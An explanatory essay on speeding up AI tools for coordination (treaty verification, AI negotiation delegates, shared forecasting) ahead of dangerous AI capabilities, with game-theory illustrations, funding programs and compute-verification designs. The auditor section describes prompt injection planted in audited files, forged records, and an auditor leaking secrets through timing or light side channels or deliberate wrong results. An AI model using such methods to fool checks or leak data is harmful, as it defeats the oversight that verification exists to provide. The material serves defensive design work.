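# Developing AI tools for coordination before dangerous AI capabilities arrive

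## The idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive

Coordination tools are AI applications that help parties with differing interests reach agreements and keep them. Verification tools let one party check whether another is keeping an agreement, for example whether a rival laboratory has stopped training a model. Negotiation tools represent a party in bargaining or mediate between parties. Shared epistemics tools produce forecasts, fact-checks and analysis that rivals could both accept ("epistemics" here means the ways people come to know things).

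Some writers on AI risk think funders and developers should speed up the development of AI coordination tools, so that governments and AI companies have them before dangerous capabilities arrive. Dangerous capabilities are AI abilities that could cause catastrophe, chiefly automated AI research, large-scale hacking, help with biological weapons, and escaping human control. The research group Forethought argued for this in a 2025 paper, but the reasoning is more than twenty years old and began as an argument about technology in general.

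### Sequencing instead of banning

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that somebody will probably build any technology that can make a lot of money, and that no ban is likely to be fully effective in a world of many independent states. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could end humanity if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Bostrom thought people can influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, sensors and diagnostics before new biological weapons arrive.

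Bostrom also wanted to speed up information technology and surveillance, partly because they make rules easier to enforce, a reason similar to the modern argument for verification tools. He put superintelligence on the same list because it could help with every other risk. People who agree that the order of technologies should be changed can still disagree completely about which should come first.

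Pessimism about bans holds up fairly well. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviewed the historical record and found no watertight ban. US export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code is so easy to copy and share, while a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has wide support, though few states seem to want the weapons anyway. On Sandberg's account, bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. Frontier AI meets only the first of these conditions. Its data centers are large, expensive and visible, but a great many people want what they produce, and nobody can decide for everyone.

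The academic version of the idea comes from *Differential technology development*, a 2022 preprint by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg. Its model case is low-emission energy. Solar power was uncompetitive for a long time, until persistent investment made it competitive. Sandberg explains that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total volume shipped, so early purchases made panels cheaper for later buyers.

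Sandbrink and colleagues name three kinds of risk-reducing technology:

- **Safety technologies** change the risky technology itself so that it does less harm. Carbon capture does this for a fossil fuel power plant.
- **Defensive technologies** leave the risky technology as it is and reduce the damage. A vaccine protects people from a leaked virus without changing anything in the laboratory that leaked it.
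- **Substitute technologies** deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does.

Sandberg counts trustworthy verification methods as safety technologies. Negotiation and forecasting tools fit less neatly, since they act on the people who make decisions about AI rather than on the AI itself. Counting them as safety technologies requires something like the wider definition of technology, including methods and the design of institutions, in which Sandbrink and colleagues saw some merit in a forum post about the preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), renamed the approach to match the new title but kept the substance.

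The approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and somebody can change when it arrives. The paper finds that both are sometimes possible, but foresight can fail badly. In Sandberg's best example, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg expects the approach to do best with simple technologies that act directly on the problem, and worse with general-purpose technologies, with effects that run through several steps, and in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. Coordination tools look rather bad by these standards, because they run on general-purpose models, work through politics, and are intended for rivals. These problems don't defeat the case for the tools, but they suggest that the comparison with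 solar power makes their prospects look better than they are.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that differential development may itself require a level of coordination that is hard to achieve, which would make it a circular way to improve coordination. This problem mostly affects efforts to slow harmful technologies. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggests that speeding up a helpful technology tends to provoke less resistance. It also doesn't require everyone to agree, which Sandberg explains with arithmetic. If any one actor can release something harmful, the chance that somebody does so by mistake approaches certainty as the number of actors grows. The same arithmetic favors helpful projects, because they need only one willing funder.

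The order in which technologies arrive can be changed by speeding up protective ones or by slowing down dangerous ones. Only the second requires rivals to agree. One can therefore read the case for coordination tools as a proposal to build the tools first, then use them to make an agreement to slow down possible. Some of these tools still need cooperation, since one funder can pay for a verification tool but both rivals have to accept it.

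### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, gave the idea a more popular form in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism," a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thought that its direction matters as well as its speed. He proposed speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack and do not concentrate power, and called this program d/acc, for defensive acceleration.

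The central idea is the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to do harm compared with how easy it is to prevent it. Vaccines that can be developed quickly and secure operating systems shift the balance toward defense, while a cheap method for engineering pathogens shifts it toward offense.

Buterin (2025) explained in *d/acc*, a follow-up essay from January, why he adds "decentralized and democratic" to "defensive". Safety plans often give power to a central authority, and he thinks that authority is often the source of the danger. He cites the Covid pandemic, in which, by his account, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Decentralized politics also needs strong defenses to survive, because where attack is easy, someone can pose as everyone's protector and stay in power permanently. In an interview, the careers organization 80,000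 Hours asked Buterin why both AI enthusiasts and people afraid of AI had liked the first essay. He answered that he had taken seriously both the fear that AI might kill everyone and the fear that it might produce a totalitarian world government.

Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge. This departs from Bostrom's view in 2002 that technologies that help attack and defense equally are an advantage if responsible countries develop them. If a responsible state were the first to get a powerful coordination tool, such as a negotiating or monitoring system, Bostrom's reasoning implies that this could be good news, while Buterin's implies that people would also need to defend against that tool.

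Buterin sorts defensive technology into physical, biological, cyber and information defense, the last of which overlaps with shared epistemics. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users attach corrections to posts and displays those that people across the political spectrum approve, rather than the most popular. The website pol.is uses a similar method to find points that otherwise opposed groups agree on. Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and the prices serve as forecasts. In the 2025 essay, Buterin describes Community Notes as built for hostile settings and pol.is for reasonably cooperative ones. He thinks prediction markets are valuable in both. He has since become more critical of the markets. The Defiant's *Vitalik Calls Out Prediction Markets* reports his complaint that their growing focus on sports and short-term crypto prices rewards constant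 engagement over insight.

D/acc has less to offer on bargaining between rivals. Its tools mostly protect people from an attacker or help a community make up its mind, whereas two states considering a treaty on AI each want the other to stop. Buterin does see the difficulty. One of his objections to slowing technology down is that restraint is unstable, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. (To critics who think AI will arrive too soon for d/acc he offers liability rules and a way to pause AI hardware, as stopgaps.)

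### Two rivals who would both rather stop

Suppose two AI developers, or two states, A and B, can each race or hold back. The numbers are invented and give the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual race has a low value because racers are less able to be cautious, do the necessary safety research, or notice signs of danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists these among the effects of racing.

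Shared epistemics tools affect what A and B believe the payoffs are. In the table, racing alone is safe for the winner. Suppose both sides come to think that any race, even an unopposed one, has a probability *p* of ending in a disaster that scores 0, the same as losing. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *p*), which falls below 3 once *p* passes 25 percent. If disaster is much worse than losing and scores −10, the threshold drops to about 7 percent. Actual estimates can be close to such a threshold. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9 percent, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called a figure of around 10 percent "almost a maximally inconvenient probability" for deciding what to do.

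Even if A and B agree about the danger, they may still race. If B races, A does better by racing too, at least if a second racer adds little to the risk. Mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual racing is stable too, and which one they get depends on whether A believes that B has also changed its mind about the danger.

Negotiation tools look for terms that both sides prefer to a race. This is trivial in the table, where the two sides are equals, and harder when one is ahead. Suppose A leads and expects 3.5 from a race, which leaves B with 0.5. A prefers racing to a plain agreement worth 3 to each. But if B hands over something worth 1, perhaps access to a market, the agreement gives A 4 and B 2, and both do better than they would in a race. Any transfer between 0.5 and 2.5 would work. A and B will disagree about how large it should be, and Bostrom warned in 2002 that strategic bargaining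 can make a treaty unattainable even when everyone would gain from it.

A signed agreement doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, because in the original table, racing in secret while the other side holds back still yields 4. Verification tools make the cheating visible, but detection is no use once the race is over. Let *q* be the probability that B detects A's cheating early enough to start racing as well, which leaves A with 1. Cheating then yields 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 3 A gets if both sides hold back, as long as *q* exceeds one third. Inspectors can therefore deter A even if they miss more than half of all cheating. If racing alone yields 10, however, they have to catch about 78 percent of it.

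Progress on one tool also lowers the requirements for the others. If both sides believe that a race has a one in five chance of ending in disaster (again scored 0), the detection rate needed in the original table drops from 33 percent to about 8 percent. However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that a coordinated pause gets more difficult as more actors become able to develop frontier AI.

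### Lead time

A and B can only use tools that are ready when they need them. A tool's lead time runs from when work on it starts until those who need it trust and use it, and building the tool may take only a small part of that time. For example, in the 1960s the United States introduced permissive action links, locks meant to prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sandberg recounts that military resentment delayed their installation for years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

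*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the typical interval between deployments of consequential new AI capabilities with the time people need to assess them and respond. Where the response depends on an agreement, that time includes the lead time of coordination tools. An interval shorter than the response time does not by itself show that the gap between capability and control is widening. Existing safeguards may already cover the new capability, or the developer may delay deployment until better ones are available. The gap widens only if capability is growing faster than control.

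Society could get coordination tools before dangerous AI capabilities by developing the tools faster or AI more slowly. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) formally models the second option, assuming that a harmful technology can become safe at a rate that tends to fall as its scale grows. In this model, waiting lets people learn more about the risks and gives them more time to reduce those risks. The falling rate is also a reason to start mitigation early, since the same effort tends to achieve more while the technology is still small.

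## Why a small head start could matter, and how to get one

The case for building coordination tools early comes mainly from Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt published in March 2025. They regard rapid AI progress as the greatest source of existential risk today, but also as a possible source of help. Since AI consists of many applications, they think people have some influence over which arrive first. They want to speed up applications that help people see what is coming, that help groups coordinate, or that address a single risk, such as systems that automate AI safety research or detect new pathogens.

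The argument has three premises. First, markets are slow to supply some helpful applications, so outsiders can make these available sooner. Second, speeding up a protective capability even slightly can mean it arrives before the danger it addresses. Third, anyone can speed up a helpful application alone, whereas slowing down a dangerous one often requires consensus.

### What markets leave undone

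Forethought expects companies to build most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, and doubts that anyone could bring an important one forward by decades. Outside funding might speed up the most lucrative or fashionable applications by only weeks or months. It might speed up an application by many months or even years if there is little profit in it, few people have thought of it, or something other than AI is holding it back.

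Part of the support for this is that money and talent keep flowing into AI, which suggests that good opportunities still outnumber the people taking them. That is a reason to think some applications are late, but not that coordination tools are among them. Vaintrob was more specific when her colleague Fin Moorhouse interviewed her about the paper on Forethought's podcast. She expects an application to be late if it provides a public good, or if its users have little money to spend on technology, such as government officials and policymakers.

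Tools for verifying treaties fit her description well. If two rival states stop racing, everyone is safer, including countries that paid nothing for the monitoring. These tools also have very few possible customers. Negotiation tools fit it less clearly. Companies would pay for help with mergers and supply contracts, so some negotiating software will appear without charitable funding, and diplomats could adapt much of it. Companies have less reason to pay for the parts that only a treaty needs, such as protecting a government's bottom line from foreign intelligence services. Forecasting tools have plenty of buyers, but a hedge fund wants forecasts that its competitors lack, while a shared epistemics tool is useful only if both rivals believe it.

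Vaintrob also thinks AI models often have an ability for months before anyone turns it into a product people can use. Most of what she and Cotton-Barratt recommend is meant to shorten this delay.

### When six months changes the order

Whether a small gain in time can reverse the order in which two capabilities arrive depends on how far apart they would otherwise arrive, which makes the claim hard to evaluate. The numbers that follow illustrate this and are not estimates for any real tool.

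Let *G* be the number of months from the danger's arrival until the tool is in use, so that *G* is negative if the tool comes first. Nobody knows *G* in advance, so suppose it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 18. The best guess is then that the tool will be a year late, with about a two in three chance that it will arrive between six months early and two and a half years late. The probability that the tool comes first is Φ(−12/18), or about 25 percent, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Bringing the tool forward by six months lowers the mean to 6 and raises the probability to Φ(−6/18), or about 37 percent.

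These 12 extra points are simply the probability that the danger arrives in the six months between the tool's new date and its old one. If the danger comes before that window, the tool is late either way. If it comes after the window, the tool would have been in time anyway. How much the same six months achieves therefore depends on the expected gap:

| Expected value of *G* | Tool comes first | Tool comes first, with six months' acceleration | Gain |
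|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months (tool three years late) | 2.3% | 4.8% | 2.5 points |
| 12 months | 25% | 37% | 12 points |
| 3 months | 43% | 57% | 13 points |
| −12 months (tool a year early) | 75% | 84% | 9 points |
| −36 months | 97.7% | 99.0% | 1.3 points |

With this much uncertainty, a six-month head start can add at most about 13 points. That matters a lot if the tool would make the difference between a safe agreement and a catastrophe, but not much if the tool is one of many things that have to go right.

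The tools furthest behind may be the ones that markets have neglected most, and by the first premise those are also the easiest to speed up substantially. A funder who looked only at the table would miss this and ignore any tool likely to be three years late. Bringing such a tool forward by two years instead of six months would raise its chance of coming first from 2 percent to 25 percent. So the choice between funding a tool in a close race and funding a neglected one depends on how much sooner the same money would bring each tool, and nobody seems to have good figures for that.

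Forethought adds that a few months may matter more when AI is advancing quickly, because models a few months apart can then differ greatly in ability. Vaintrob gives the example of treaty negotiation tools that are a month away from their next big improvement. She says getting that improvement a month sooner could be huge if the negotiators are facing a serious problem at the time. If everything happened six times as fast, *G* would have a mean of 2 months and a standard deviation of 3, and a one-month acceleration would raise the probability from 25 to 37 percent, as a six-month acceleration did before. This calculation assumes that everything speeds up together. Software development might speed up that much, but a foreign ministry that needs a year to decide whether it trusts a piece of software will probably still need most of that year.

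A tool that arrives only a day before the danger is also of little use. Suppose the parties need 12 months with the tool to bring an agreement into force. The tool then has to arrive at least 12 months before the danger, and speeding up its development by six months raises the probability of that from 9 to 16 percent. That is a gain of 7 percentage points, instead of 12, and failure is still much more likely than success.

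### Speeding up without permission

In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the familiar reasons for speeding up good applications rather than slowing down bad ones. Speeding up good applications meets less resistance and doesn't need general agreement. They add that talking one investor out of a dangerous project may just leave room for another investor.

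The claim in the appendices that almost everyone will support faster progress on beneficial applications is rather strong. As a counterexample, Vaintrob herself mentioned in the podcast that some governments have banned meat alternatives, which supporters see as purely helpful. She thinks such bans are rare, and much less likely for AI applications. That may be too optimistic for verification tools, since a government with a secret military program has a reason to oppose a tool that could reveal it.

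Acting alone also has a well-known danger, the unilateralist's curse, which Vaintrob raised. If many people can each go ahead with a project on their own judgment, whoever does is likely to be the person who most overestimates its benefits. This applies to coordination tools because some could do harm, for instance by helping a small clique take power.

Forethought concludes from these premises that perhaps 30 percent of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications, and that more than half might reasonably do so once the applications become very important. AI will do a growing share of important work, so the people who direct it will have more leverage. Many teams can also build tools at the same time, whereas people in politics tend to compete for a few positions of influence.

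The 30 percent covers every group of applications, including automated safety research, not just coordination tools. Vaintrob called it "just a loose number" on the podcast, and guessed that it would mean at least five times as many people as were then doing this work. The premises support moving people into the field, but they give little indication of how many, because that depends on how quickly the returns fall as more people join and on what those people would otherwise do.

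### One negotiation tool and four ways to gain time

A small team might want to help a dozen governments negotiate a limit on AI training. In ordinary talks, each new draft requires research, informal conversations, formal discussion and perhaps a vote, so the parties get through only a few drafts. Vaintrob sketches an alternative in which each government has an AI delegate with information about what the government wants and is willing to disclose. The delegates test a huge number of proposals with one another, then bring a promising one to the human representatives, who can accept or refuse it.

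The team can't do much about the underlying learning algorithms. Vaintrob sets these aside as too general, since better algorithms would improve dangerous applications along with helpful ones. Forethought recommends working on four other inputs.

**Data and benchmarks.** A model needs examples of good negotiating, or at least a way to tell good from bad. The team could start with invented negotiations. For example, two governments might bargain over a cap on computing power, the number of inspections and access to chips. The designers decide how much each government cares about each issue, and show each delegate only its own side's values. Because the designers know both sides' values, they can work out the best possible deal and compare it with the delegates' deal. If the best deal is worth 10 to the two sides together and the delegates agree on one worth 7, they score 70 percent.

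With a score like this, the delegates can practice against each other thousands of times without a human grader, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. A published benchmark also gives other developers a target, and offering a prize for a good benchmark may achieve more than collecting data directly.

Training delegates with a score that counts only what they win for their own side will produce hard bargainers, but if the score counts only the total gains of all sides, no government has a reason to trust its delegate. The invented negotiations are also tidier than real ones, in which governments often don't know how much they care about an issue until they have to give something up. Records of real talks would help, but governments keep many of the most useful ones secret.

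**Scaffolding** is software around a model that divides a task into steps and gives the model tools and memory. For the negotiation tool, it might store each government's red lines, have the model draft several hundred packages, and have a second model reject any that cross a line. Developers can combine scaffolding with better prompts and fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task. Vaintrob recalled a study from around late 2023 by the research group Epoch AI, in which improvements of this kind helped a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times the computing power. She was quoting from memory, and those models are now old. Still, a small team can sometimes get results from today's model that would otherwise have to wait for a later one.

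**Computing power.** As AI systems do more research themselves, progress on an application depends increasingly on how much computing power it gets. An AI company could have its systems spend a month improving the delegates or a coding product. More computing power also helps during the talks, when the tool could explore many possible agreements and estimate how different coalitions of governments would react to each. Our small team doesn't control a data center, so it has to persuade a company or a government to provide the computing power. Of the four, this is the one the team is least able to do on its own.

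**Barriers to use.** A diplomat can't paste her government's bottom line into a commercial chatbot, however capable the chatbot is. She might need a version that runs on the ministry's own machines, an interface she can follow under pressure, and some proof that the system deletes what she enters. More than one government also needs to trust the developer. Forethought counts meeting these needs as part of accelerating an application, along with preparing institutions to adopt it.

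Vaintrob said repeatedly on the podcast that she was worried about adoption. People in international relations are very hesitant to automate, in some cases for good reason. When Moorhouse asked what they might regret in ten years, she named slow institutions and legal obstacles as problems to start on early, and they imagined having built an impressive AI negotiator that nobody used. They also discussed remedies such as prizes, early prototypes, and a promise to pay any developer who gets enough people to use a tool.

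These worries affect the arithmetic because *G* counts from the date the tool is in use. Suppose the software takes 12 months to build and the ministries take 30 months to test it, clear it with their security services and get used to it. Finishing the software six months sooner gains the full six months if the ministries won't look at it until it is finished, but may gain nothing if they can do most of their work with early versions while the team is still building. A crude early version can therefore be valuable even if no government would use it in real talks, because it lets the ministries start their slower work. Similarly, Vaintrob likes small near-term applications because they build skills and show that people are interested.

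### Who has paid for this work

Several funders have acted on some version of this argument since the paper came out. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit, ran the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, a 12-week program from July to October for people building AI tools for coordination and epistemics. Fellows received stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to work on roadmaps and prototypes, with the chance of further support afterwards. According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, several projects have continued, some with the foundation's money, but further fellowships are uncertain.

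The largest program is British. The government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £49.8 million on tools that let AI agents deal safely with agents they have no reason to trust. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), from February, offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million. It covered several of the things that the imaginary team needs:

- software that can bargain on a client's behalf;
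- simulated negotiations and benchmarks;
- safeguards to stop another party from talking an agent out of its goals.

ARIA also plans an "Arena", an open competition with an initial prize pool of £8 million. Agents will score points for completing their tasks and for following their security rules, such as not leaking data, while red teams compete to make the agents break those rules. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice put the contract for building the Arena at up to £10 million over up to three years.

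ARIA's schedule shows how easily a head start can disappear. The agency originally planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* page now gives early 2027. That delay of roughly half a year is about as long as the acceleration in the illustration above, and it happened in a well-funded program. ARIA also doesn't expect to invite proposals for pilots and production software until mid-2027, so funding for adoption, which may well be the slowest part, comes last. The Arena will also test commerce more than diplomacy, since ARIA describes a small economy in which agents run organizations, make payments and sell real products.

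Funding for shared epistemics tools has been less steady. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, offered about $8–10 million in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, typically $100,000 to $1 million per project. The money was for forecasting systems, fact-checkers and similar tools. Applications closed in early February 2026. Less than three weeks later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It kept evaluating the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer projects than planned.

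Two other funders support related work:

- The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, has a funding area for tools that help people with conflicting interests, which it describes in Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*. One of the grants listed by the Cooperative AI Foundation gives Harvard University $213,707 over 2024–2027 for AI in humanitarian crisis negotiation. In June 2026 it announced a larger fund, of up to $10 million, in Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. That money is for making large populations of AI agents safe, which overlaps with coordination tools where it pays for testing how agents establish their identity and make commitments.
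- In Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability*, a call that closed on October 31, 2026, the institute offered grants of typically $30,000 to $100,000. Tools for collective deliberation and decision-making were among its examples, along with monitoring of AI agents. It expects to take about three months to review applications, so it will probably not announce results before early 2027.

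None of these programs is devoted to agreements on AI between rival states or rival developers. Most fund general components that somebody would still have to adapt, test with officials and persuade both sides to accept. Starting there is sensible because the components have other uses if treaty talks never happen. But it leaves a gap in funding for those later steps, which are also where markets are least likely to help.

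### Will the head start last, and what might it cost?

Markets may undo much of the benefit. Forethought accepts that strong and lasting gains are hard to achieve. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity pays for a tool, investors who would have built it may put their money elsewhere. Automation may later make the same work so cheap that doing it early makes little difference. If such effects shrank a six-month gain to two months, the chance that the tool arrives before the dangerous capability would rise from 25 percent to 29 percent, rather than 37 percent.

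The reply in the appendices is that markets may take a year or two to adjust, and that funders can choose tools with little commercial appeal, or work that AI will be slow to automate because it involves people. Funders can also try to influence the market instead of competing with it, by showing that a tool is valuable. They tend to agree that there are gaps. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects some problems with interacting agents to go unaddressed, and ARIA's program thesis describes its goals as unlikely to be achieved without the agency. This is weak evidence, since every funder has to believe something similar about its own program.

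The reply seems right for treaty tools, but the tools that markets neglect often have few users, and cautious ones. A funder who avoids competing with investors will therefore tend to fund tools that are slow to catch on, which makes early work on adoption more important and the six months harder to gain.

Newer models could also make this work obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier generations of translation software. The same could happen to forecasting tools. Coefficient Giving thought that general models might match the best human forecasters before 2030 without special tuning, but it still wanted to fund specialized work. Vaintrob compares some current projects to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way, so it may be better to help build the next excavator.

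Obsolescence is less damaging than it sounds, though, because the ordering argument doesn't depend on a lasting advantage. In the illustration, the tool would have arrived six months later anyway, and the whole benefit came from the chance that the danger would arrive during those six months. Vaintrob similarly argues that an improvement can be worth having even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete, as long as people need it before then.

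Obsolescence should affect which projects people choose. Forethought recommends building for the near future, which is easier to predict, or working on things like good datasets that remain useful when the models change. Scaffolding written for one model may be useless within a year. A negotiation benchmark should last longer, at least until models get full marks, and a ministry's experience with AI delegates should remain useful through several changes of model. Early gains can also compound. A better forecasting tool might produce data that researchers use to build its successor sooner than they otherwise could.

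Speeding up any AI application might also speed up AI in general and bring the dangers closer. Forethought considers automated negotiation peripheral to AI progress. It could shorten the time to powerful AI by adding to excitement about AI and attracting investment, or lengthen it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and the net effect is probably very small. Automated research could have a larger effect, because progress in automating one field may help automate others, including AI research itself. In such cases, according to the appendices, people have to weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against having less time for everything else.

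In the illustration, suppose the six months' work on the tool also brings the danger forward by one month. The mean of *G* is then 7 instead of 6, and the chance that the tool comes first drops from 37 percent to about 35, still well above the original 25. These percentages cover only which comes first, so a funder would also have to count the month lost by people working on every other safeguard. But a whole month seems far too much for programs this small compared with the AI industry's own spending.

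Coefficient Giving defends its forecasting program similarly, saying that the sums are modest, that the projects concern particular uses rather than fundamental improvements to models, and that it tried to avoid rewarding capabilities with "agentic or deceptive potential". That last precaution is hard to apply to negotiation, because a useful delegate has to pursue its client's goals over many rounds, work out what the other side wants, and decide what to hide. Safety researchers would rather a badly controlled AI didn't have these abilities. So even if a negotiation tool does little to speed up AI overall, it could add to one of the dangers it is supposed to help with if developers train it carelessly.

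A more basic objection is that rivals often fail to agree because at least one of them would rather win than stop, not because they lack tools. If so, an early tool might go unused, or one side might use it to get ahead.

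## Tools for verifying agreements

Verification tools are most useful to a government that would stop if it could be sure its rival had stopped too.

"AI verification" can mean using an AI system to check whether someone is keeping an agreement on any subject, for example by reading a fishing company's records to see whether it stuck to its quota. It can also mean building equipment that checks whether someone is keeping an agreement about AI, for example whether a data center is training a model that its owner promised not to train. This equipment may contain no AI, only optical fiber, simple circuits and some cryptography.

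Better AI models will improve the fishing auditor almost automatically, but people will still have to install the verification equipment in data centers. The two kinds of tool overlap when an AI system analyzes the evidence this equipment collects.

### An AI auditor that keeps secrets

In 2026 Forethought sketched a confidential AI auditor that could check many kinds of agreement. Suppose states A and B have agreed on a maximum size for training runs, and B wants to know whether A is complying. A doesn't want B's officials to read its files, which contain military secrets and methods that B could copy. The audit would go roughly like this:

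1. A and B hire the auditor together and agree on the questions, such as whether any organization in A started a training run above the limit between March and June.
2. A gives the auditor access to all its relevant data.
3. The auditor looks for evidence and for gaps. If some emails mention a project that has no budget, it requests the budget.
4. It sends both sides the same report, which answers the agreed questions. The report also covers how good the auditor's access was and whether anyone seemed to be distorting the results.
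5. The auditor's operator deletes A's data.

Looking for gaps is the part that most needs a capable AI. In the sketch, the auditor keeps a set of hypotheses and works out how far each piece of evidence supports them. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent probability that A has a secret training project, then finds electricity bills that are six times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, or a probability of 40 percent. That isn't enough to accuse anybody, but the auditor can use it to decide where to look next.

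Structured transparency reveals the answer to an agreed question without revealing the underlying data. Human inspectors can't offer this, because they remember what they see. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that code can do better, because both sides can inspect every byte of a program and confirm that it passes on only what the job requires. He describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organization.

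His argument only partly applies to an AI auditor. People can read a short program and see what it does, but nobody can read the billions of numbers inside a language model and work out whether it will be fair and discreet. A and B would have to restrict its output instead. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) mentions a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, which allows an AI auditor only four replies: true, false, unsure and error. Each reply carries at most two bits of information, so a malicious auditor would need at least 64 questions to leak a 128-bit encryption key. A would therefore want to limit the number of questions.

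A more basic weakness is that A controls almost everything the auditor sees. It could prepare a false set of records in which the secret project never existed, and AI makes such forgeries easy. It could also plant text in its files that tells the auditor to ignore what it finds (prompt injection). Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to detect whether their surroundings are fake, and measuring how often they succeed. Evidence that A doesn't control, such as satellite images or a foreign supplier's invoices, should help, because A's forgery has to match it.

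Secrets can also leak through side channels, which are routes not intended for communication. The auditor's computer could encode information in the timing of its messages, or in slight variations in the light it sends down a fiber. It could also return a wrong result on purpose. If the two sides release a report only when their computers agree, the error blocks the report, and B learns one bit from the report's absence. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

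A and B also need a computer they both trust. A will worry that a computer built by B copies files, and B will worry that one built by A gives whatever verdict A wants. Many recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's owner and certifies which program is running. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial secrets, but he wouldn't rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Cankaya is more pessimistic about chips in general, citing researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This left the layout unchanged and made the sabotage nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. A also has to trust the hardware to delete the files, since A can't see whether a copy remains.

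Forethought considers the auditor technically harder than some of its other ideas, and suggests starting with commercial work. An auditor might confirm that a company in a lawsuit has withheld only legally privileged documents, or that a manufacturer sources its materials ethically, without naming the suppliers. Courts can punish lying in such cases, so the auditor doesn't have to be quite as hard to fool.

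### Checking that chips run inference and not training

Compute verification means checking what AI chips do. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists several claims that compute verification could be used to prove. One is that a set of chips runs only inference (using a finished model to answer requests) and no training (adjusting the numbers inside a model to improve it). An agreement to pause the development of new models would probably allow inference and restrict training, but the same chips can do both, so counting a party's chips reveals little about whether it is complying.

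Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes in detail how B could check. He published it partly to get corrections from experts. The design first groups A's chips into units of perhaps a few hundred, each with only a few monitored fibers leading in and out. A splitter on each fiber, little more than two strands of glass fused together, copies the light into a device called a network tap.

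The tap turns the traffic into hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. A hash reveals nothing useful about the data, but it changes completely if anyone alters the data. A keeps the traffic and B receives only the hashes, which commits A to one version of events without revealing it to B.

A also has to trust the tap, which B may have built, so A gets a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes from its own records. A then retransmits the signal with its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. B's tap gets a copy of the retransmission to confirm that A changed nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a similar tap that needs no processor trusted by both sides. According to the paper, a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

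Taps have a practical advantage over security features inside the chips. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to any existing AI data center.

B can't tell from the hashes alone whether A was training a model. To find out, B picks some of them at random, perhaps months later, and A must produce the matching data, along with the model, inputs and software settings it says it used. A loads these into a sealed environment in its data center with at least three separate computing systems, including one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one from a third party. Each system checks the data against the hash and repeats the computation. For example, if A says that an approved model gave a certain answer to a prompt, running the model on that prompt should produce the same answer. The systems compare their findings, and only a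 brief result leaves the sealed environment.

Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because computers round off their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the last digits, and AI chips vary the order for speed. Cankaya argues that A can solve this by recording a few settings. Only one of them, the number of requests a chip handles together, changes from moment to moment during inference. He has shown that this works for a small model, Qwen3 4B, but he has not yet made the software efficient.

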